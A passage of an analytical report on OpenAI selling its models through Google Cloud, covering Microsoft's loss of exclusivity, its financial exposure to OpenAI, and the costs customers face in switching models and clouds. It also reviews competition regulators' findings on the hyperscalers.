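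Investors reacted more clearly on 28 October, when Microsoft's shares rose more than 4% in after-hours trading. Azure had grown 48% in the three months to September, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results, beating the company's forecast of about 45%. Profit was also higher, and capital spending lower, than analysts expected, so Azure may not explain the whole rise.

That was the first full quarter in which AWS customers could buy OpenAI's models for production use. Azure had grown 40% in the three months to March, before Microsoft gave up its exclusivity, so there is no obvious sign that losing it hurt Azure.

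Microsoft (2026) told investors in July that demand still exceeded its capacity, so if a customer left for AWS, Microsoft could probably sell that capacity to someone else. Azure's growth also includes the computing that OpenAI buys for itself, which could hide a loss of other customers.

### Did Microsoft lose an advantage or reduce a risk?

Foley asked two colleagues at Directions on Microsoft, a research firm that follows the company, about the April agreement. Wes Miller saw it partly as an admission that neither Microsoft nor OpenAI was "in a clear leadership position anymore". He also thought it would help with regulators worried that Microsoft was locking customers in.

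David Berry was more positive about Microsoft's position. He argued that the company could now "pick the best of the best models to offer", while OpenAI would have to keep its models good enough to attract cloud companies. He said Microsoft was reducing its exposure to OpenAI and working with Anthropic, arguably the industry leader.

These views are compatible. Microsoft gave up a real advantage, but it was worth less once businesses also wanted Claude. What Microsoft kept may matter more, particularly its shares in OpenAI and its license to use OpenAI's technology through 2032.

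#### What one customer is worth

Suppose the insurer spends $25,000 a month on GPT-6 Astra through Azure and then moves to Google Cloud. As in the earlier example, running the model costs Microsoft 35% of what the insurer pays. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of these sales, so it loses the remaining 65%, or $16,250 a month.

Microsoft may recover some of that loss. If OpenAI's revenue share covers sales through Google, and Microsoft receives the reported 20% of the full price, it gets $5,000 a month, which reduces its net loss to $11,250 a month. A company that uses OpenAI's models for the first time through Google would bring Microsoft the same $5,000 at no cost. Microsoft would need between two and three such customers to make up for each one that left Azure.

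However, OpenAI's total payments to Microsoft are capped. If OpenAI is going to reach the cap anyway, extra sales through Google mean that Microsoft gets the insurer's $5,000 sooner, but no more money in total. The revenue share therefore protects Microsoft less against losing customers than it first appears to.

Microsoft's shareholding is better protection because it has no such limit. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after the October 2025 restructuring. At the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking a year later, a 27% stake would be worth $378 billion, although Microsoft's percentage is probably lower now because OpenAI has sold shares to Amazon and others. If selling through Google raised OpenAI's value by 1%, Microsoft would gain billions of dollars on paper.

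The shareholding can also reduce Microsoft's reported profit. According to Microsoft, it cut net income by $3.1 billion in the September quarter of 2025 and added $207 million in the same quarter of 2026. Investors have to look at the figures without OpenAI to see how Microsoft's own business is doing.

### How much of Microsoft's business still depends on OpenAI?

Berry's point about exposure applies to Microsoft's choice of models, but much less to its revenue. OpenAI is one of Microsoft's largest customers, and the April agreement did not change that.

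Microsoft's *backlog* is revenue that business customers have contracted to pay but Microsoft has not yet earned. Foley notes that OpenAI's 45% share of the backlog at the end of 2025 worried some market watchers because they were unsure how OpenAI would become profitable.

| End of | Microsoft's backlog | Growth over a year | Growth without OpenAI | OpenAI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $625 billion | More than 100% | Not given here | 45% |
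| March 2026 | $627 billion | 99% | 26% | Not published |
| June 2026 | $678 billion | 84% | 25% | Roughly 32% to 41%, estimated |
| September 2026 | $677 billion | 73% | No clear figure | No clear figure |

The June estimate comes from Microsoft's growth rates. Its backlog a year earlier was about $368 billion. If none of that had been OpenAI's, 25% growth would have brought other customers' backlog to $460 billion by June 2026. OpenAI would account for the remaining $218 billion, or 32%. OpenAI's share was probably higher, because it already had some Azure commitments in 2025.

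The upper figure is based on the assumption that OpenAI's commitments haven't grown since December, when they were worth about $281 billion. That seems reasonable, because Microsoft said all the growth between March and June came from customers other than frontier model companies. OpenAI's share was therefore falling but still large.

The Google deal doesn't directly reduce this backlog. OpenAI owes Microsoft for the computing it has promised to buy, no matter where it sells its models. New customers from Google may even make OpenAI slightly better able to pay. The larger danger for Microsoft is that OpenAI's total sales grow too slowly to cover its commitments.

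#### Two figures that seem to conflict

In August 2026, Corden (2026) called Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI a huge risk in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, which reported an analysis of Microsoft's filings. The week before, Microsoft had told investors that nearly 90% of its cloud revenue came from customers other than frontier model companies.

Both figures can be right, because Microsoft's cloud revenue includes much besides AI, such as Office subscriptions and databases. The $24.1 billion that Microsoft recorded from OpenAI in the year to June is about 11% of its $214 billion cloud revenue. It is roughly two thirds of Microsoft's AI revenue, which was running at about $37 billion a year, judging by the March quarter.

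Investors who worry that OpenAI might fail can take some comfort from the 90%, because most of Microsoft's business would survive. The 70% matters more to investors who bought the shares because Microsoft's AI sales are growing quickly.

On the October call, Nadella seemed to criticise this kind of dependence. He contrasted selling to many businesses with having "like four customers who buy a lot of capacity from you", which he said was "not a business". Millward took this as an apparent swipe at other cloud companies. The remark is also awkward for Microsoft, since OpenAI alone had just provided about 11% of its quarterly revenue.

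Anthropic is now also a large Microsoft customer. According to Herrera, it has committed to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing between November 2026 and May 2033, even if it doesn't use all of it. That averages about $1.7 billion a quarter, roughly a sixth of what OpenAI brought in during the September quarter. Anthropic's spending makes Microsoft less dependent on OpenAI, but not less dependent on AI developers as a group.

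### Claude and Microsoft's own models

Microsoft has done more to reduce its dependence on OpenAI for models. It began well before the Google deal, both in what it sells on Azure and in its own products.

Azure customers can buy Anthropic's Claude models alongside OpenAI's. According to Microsoft, more than 10,000 customers had used more than one model on Microsoft Foundry by April 2026, and the number using both Claude and GPT had doubled in a quarter. In July, the company said that the number of customers building with models from several developers had grown fivefold since the start of the year. Levi Strauss, for example, uses both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for its company-wide AI agents.

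Microsoft has also expanded Copilot, its assistant for office work, beyond OpenAI's models. In March 2026, it added Copilot Cowork, which uses Anthropic's technology, and made newer Claude models available to Copilot users who previously had only OpenAI's, Jain reports. Nadella told investors in April that he used Claude Opus to generate work in Excel and Codex to check it.

Microsoft can also switch models without asking the customer to do anything. Copilot's *auto mode* sends each task to the model predicted to offer the best mix of quality, speed and cost. At the insurer, a small, cheap model may total a column of claims, while a more capable one may rebuild the annual forecast. By October, 90% of Copilot requests used auto mode, according to Millward.

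This works because Microsoft keeps the customer's documents, the conversation and the surrounding software separate from the model. Nadella said in July that this separation makes every model "substitutable". His claim may be too strong for difficult work, where a different model can make different mistakes, but it is more plausible for routine tasks such as summarising an email.

Microsoft also develops its own models, called MAI. In July it reported more than a dozen new ones, including MAI-Thinking-1, its first *reasoning model*, which works through a problem in steps before answering. It said MAI-Code-1-Flash matched GPT-5.6 on the most common Excel tasks at a much lower cost, and another MAI model had cut the cost of chips for voice features in its business software by 89%.

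These figures are Microsoft's own and mostly concern narrow tasks. They suggest Microsoft can replace OpenAI's models where a small model is good enough. They aren't evidence that it could do without OpenAI or Anthropic for the hardest work, and OpenAI has released several more capable models since GPT-5.6. Microsoft says developers using MAI-Code-1-Flash in its GitHub Copilot coding tool can still choose OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models.

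Microsoft also has a financial reason to keep using GPT. Its license is royalty-free, so it mainly pays for computing when Copilot uses GPT, but it presumably also has to pay Anthropic when Copilot uses Claude. If the two models do a task equally well, GPT will often be cheaper for Microsoft.

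## Does selling through three clouds give customers more choice and the market more competition?

Once Google opens the models to everyone, its cloud customers will find it easier to switch from Gemini to GPT-6. The deal helps customers much less if they want to move from one cloud to another. Competition between models will probably increase, but more of it will happen inside catalogues that three companies control.

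### What it costs to switch

*Lock-in* is the cost of switching supplier, including fees and staff time. It affects even customers who never switch, because their supplier knows that leaving is expensive. Suppose the insurer plans to use a service for two years and replacing it would cost $60,000. The supplier could charge up to $2,500 a month more than a competitor before switching would save the insurer money.

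A business can be locked in to a model, a cloud, or both. The insurer is locked in to a model if its program depends on how that model behaves, and to a cloud if its files, permissions and contracts are there.

#### From Gemini to GPT-6 on Google Cloud

Suppose the insurer had built its claims program with Gemini and now wants GPT-6 Astra. Before October, it would have had to buy Astra outside Google Cloud and do extra vetting and setup. If that work cost $40,000 and adapting the program to Astra cost $60,000, the deal would save the insurer most of the $40,000 but none of the $60,000.

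The insurer's engineers wrote their instructions by trial and error with Gemini. The same instructions may lead Astra to ask for documents that the policyholder has already sent, so the engineers have to test Astra on old claims and rewrite the instructions that don't work. They may also have to change the format of the requests their program sends to the model.

A Flexible Savings Plan would also make it easier for the insurer to switch models, because the discount covers models from several developers. But the insurer would lose the discount if it left Google Cloud, which gives it a reason to stay even if it becomes less dependent on Gemini.

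#### From Azure to Google Cloud with GPT-6

Suppose a travel company runs a booking assistant on Azure with GPT-6 Astra and wants to move it to Google Cloud. It can keep the same model, so most of its instructions and tests still apply. But it could have done this before the deal by moving everything else to Google and buying Astra directly from OpenAI. The deal saves it from dealing with an extra supplier, which is a fairly small part of the work. If it has already upgraded to GPT-6.2 Astra on Azure, it might have to go back to an older model.

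The company also has to move its data, for which cloud companies have traditionally charged *egress fees*. At an illustrative 10 cents per gigabyte, moving 200 terabytes of booking records would cost $20,000. In Britain, Microsoft and AWS agreed to drop these fees for customers who switch and to give them at least 180 days to move, according to *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) from the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the country's competition regulator. The waiver applies even if a customer is moving only one service. Microsoft also plans to connect its data centres directly to Google's by early 2027.

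Hogg and Bulla (2026), in *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive*, argue that ending egress fees does little for competition and that lawmakers should look at how hyperscalers bundle their products. They are probably right about their example of a travel company, which may well spend more than $20,000 on engineers. But the fees can deter a small firm with a large archive. The CMA's *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025) found that the fees most affect smaller customers and those with a lot of stored data.

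Permissions don't move with the data. The travel company has set rules on Azure for which employees and programs can open which records, and someone has to recreate and check those rules in Google's system. In November 2026 the CMA was still asking developers about permission systems and how easily they could switch, with replies due on 3 December, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence on Cloud Developers’ IAM and Kubernetes Use* (2026).

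If the company built its assistant with Microsoft's Foundry Agent Service, it will probably have to rebuild much of the software around the model too. Coding agents such as Codex could make this cheaper, and the CMA expects such agents to reduce the work of switching clouds at least somewhat.

The travel company can't use Codex to get out of a contract, though. If it was counting on the assistant for $500,000 of its Azure spend commitment, it might still have to pay Microsoft that amount while also paying Google to run the assistant. The CMA found that spend commitments can influence where customers run their work but don't harm competition, because other cloud companies can still compete profitably for the business. Google could, for example, offer a discount that covers the $500,000, but that helps the travel company only if it is a large enough customer to get the discount.

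Microsoft's other software can also make the move more expensive. The CMA found that Microsoft charges AWS and Google more for some products than it charges some of its own cloud customers. A company that keeps its bookings in Microsoft's SQL Server database could therefore pay more to run it on Google Cloud.

| Cost of switching | Gemini to GPT-6 on Google Cloud | GPT-6 from Azure to Google Cloud |
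|---|---|---|
| Vetting a supplier | Mostly avoided | Needed if Google is new to the company |
| Moving data | None | Free for eligible UK customers, may cost money elsewhere |
| Permissions | Small additions | Must be recreated |
| Instructions and tests | Much of the work remains | Mostly reusable with the same model version |
| Agent tools | Depends on how the agent was built | Probably need rebuilding |
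| Spend commitment | Stays with Google | Azure commitment still applies |

In its 2025 investigation, the CMA found that less than 1% of customers change clouds each year. Large customers are more likely to use several clouds, but most of their spending still goes to one. Offering GPT-6 in Model Garden probably won't change either pattern much, and it removes one reason for Google's customers to leave.

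### Competition between models and between clouds

OpenAI and Google both say the deal gives customers more choice. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said it gives them "even more choice in how they use frontier AI", according to *OpenAI Brings Frontier Models and Codex to Google Cloud's Model Garden*. Google's customers do get more choice, although they already had Gemini and Claude.

A third family of models can help even a customer that keeps using Gemini. The insurer could run 1,000 old claims through all three and use the results in its next price negotiation with Google. If Astra makes fewer mistakes, Google has to improve Gemini or lower its price to keep the insurer on Gemini. The insurer's threat to switch was weaker when it would have had to vet OpenAI first.

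No cloud company can now keep OpenAI's models from its rivals' customers, as Microsoft could until April. If Google stopped selling them, customers could still get them from AWS, Azure or OpenAI. But OpenAI can still limit where it sells a product, as it apparently has with Frontier.

The deal could also increase competition between clouds, because a company that ruled out Google Cloud for lacking OpenAI's best models can now consider it. This matters because Google is much smaller than its two main competitors in Europe. According to the CMA, Microsoft and AWS each had 30% to 40% of the market for basic cloud infrastructure in the UK and the European Economic Area in 2024, while Google had 5% to 10%.

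It isn't clear how many such companies there are. The CMA found in July 2025 that AI played only a limited role in customers' choice of cloud, though it expected that role to grow. If this is still true, the deal will move few customers between clouds, and Microsoft's exclusivity held back competition less than it seemed to. The CMA's evidence predates the rapid spread of coding agents, so AI may influence customers' choice more now.

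Having more sellers hasn't obviously made OpenAI's models cheaper, since AWS and Azure both match OpenAI's own prices for at least some of them. Large customers may get private discounts, though.

#### The power of the three hyperscalers

The main argument against the deal is that it makes model developers more dependent on three large cloud companies. Hu reports that these hyperscalers are becoming the main sales channels for leading AI developers. The hyperscalers collect customers' payments, set many of the conditions of access and keep a share of the revenue. 최 adds that the hyperscalers' marketplaces, spend commitments and data controls already directly influence which models companies choose.

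The cloud providers also have a financial interest in which model a customer picks. Google probably earns most when the insurer picks Gemini, and its investment in Anthropic gives it a reason to prefer Claude to GPT-6.

Bologa (2026) reports in *AI Antitrust* that Gail Slater, a former head of antitrust at the US Department of Justice, worries about a dominant cloud company favouring its own AI through pricing, access to computing, bundling or technical integration. Google could do this without removing GPT-6 from its catalogue. For example, it might offer Gemini in a German data centre six months before GPT-6. An insurer that has to process data in Germany would then choose Gemini even if GPT-6 were better. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether Google had favoured Gemini or had needed longer to prepare GPT-6. There is no evidence that Google has done this.

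A new developer could find it harder to compete, because reaching the same customers as OpenAI may require agreements with three companies that sell their own models or hold shares in its competitors. Smaller cloud companies could also lose customers if they can't offer the same models, although Microsoft's April agreement allows OpenAI to sell through them too.

The hyperscalers don't control every sale. Anthropic made 53% of its 2025 revenue outside Amazon's and Google's clouds, and OpenAI still sells directly to businesses. The hyperscalers' power also doesn't depend on this deal. Without it, Google would still control Model Garden, but its customers would have one fewer leading developer to choose from. Concern about that power therefore supports rules on how hyperscalers treat competing models more than it supports a return to exclusivity.

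### What competition authorities have found

No competition authority appears to have commented publicly on the October deal. Authorities have studied earlier partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers, and several are now investigating or regulating the cloud market.

A January 2025 staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) examined AI partnerships involving Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft. Staff warned that the partnerships could affect other companies' access to computing and engineers, and make it more expensive for AI developers to switch clouds. They also noted that cloud companies could get sensitive information about their partners that others couldn't. The report did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

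OpenAI can now sell through any cloud, but its promise to buy $388 billion of computing from Microsoft and Amazon still limits how freely it can change suppliers. The concern about information now also applies to Google, which can see how much its customers spend on OpenAI's models.

In March 2025 the CMA decided that it couldn't investigate Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because it found that Microsoft had a lot of influence over OpenAI but did not control it. The decision was about the CMA's legal powers and did not settle whether the partnership harmed competition.

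Four months later, the CMA's cloud investigation found that competition was not working well because of the market power of Microsoft and AWS, barriers to switching, and Microsoft's software licensing. As an illustration, the CMA calculated that UK customers would pay about £500 million more a year if prices were 5% above a competitive level.

The CMA has since relied partly on voluntary changes, such as waiving egress fees. On 16 October 2026, five days before the OpenAI announcement, it said AWS and Microsoft had reduced switching fees but had to do more (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more*).

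The same day, the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) recommended giving Microsoft *strategic market status* in business software, which would let the regulator impose specific rules on it. The CMA must decide by 13 February 2027. It may also do further work on cloud licensing and AI features, according to EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026). Licensing rules that made it cheaper to run Microsoft's database on Google Cloud could help the travel company more than the OpenAI deal does.

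The European Commission has decided to subject Azure and AWS to extra obligations under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on large technology platforms. Microsoft and Amazon have six months to comply, according to Telecompaper's *Microsoft Azure, AWS to face extra EU competition checks*. As of March 2026, Brazil's competition authority was also investigating Microsoft's conduct in business software and cloud computing, and Japan's was examining whether Azure makes it harder to combine services from different clouds.

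The US Department of Justice is making inquiries about Nvidia's $12.93 billion deal to buy Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models, Bologa reports. One concern is that Nvidia could steer developers who use the platform towards its own chips. A cloud company could similarly use its catalogue to steer customers towards its own models.

The British and European measures on cloud services are aimed mainly at Microsoft and AWS, the two largest providers. General competition law still applies to Google Cloud, but neither the proposed UK designation nor the EU decision covers how Google treats GPT-6 compared with Gemini.
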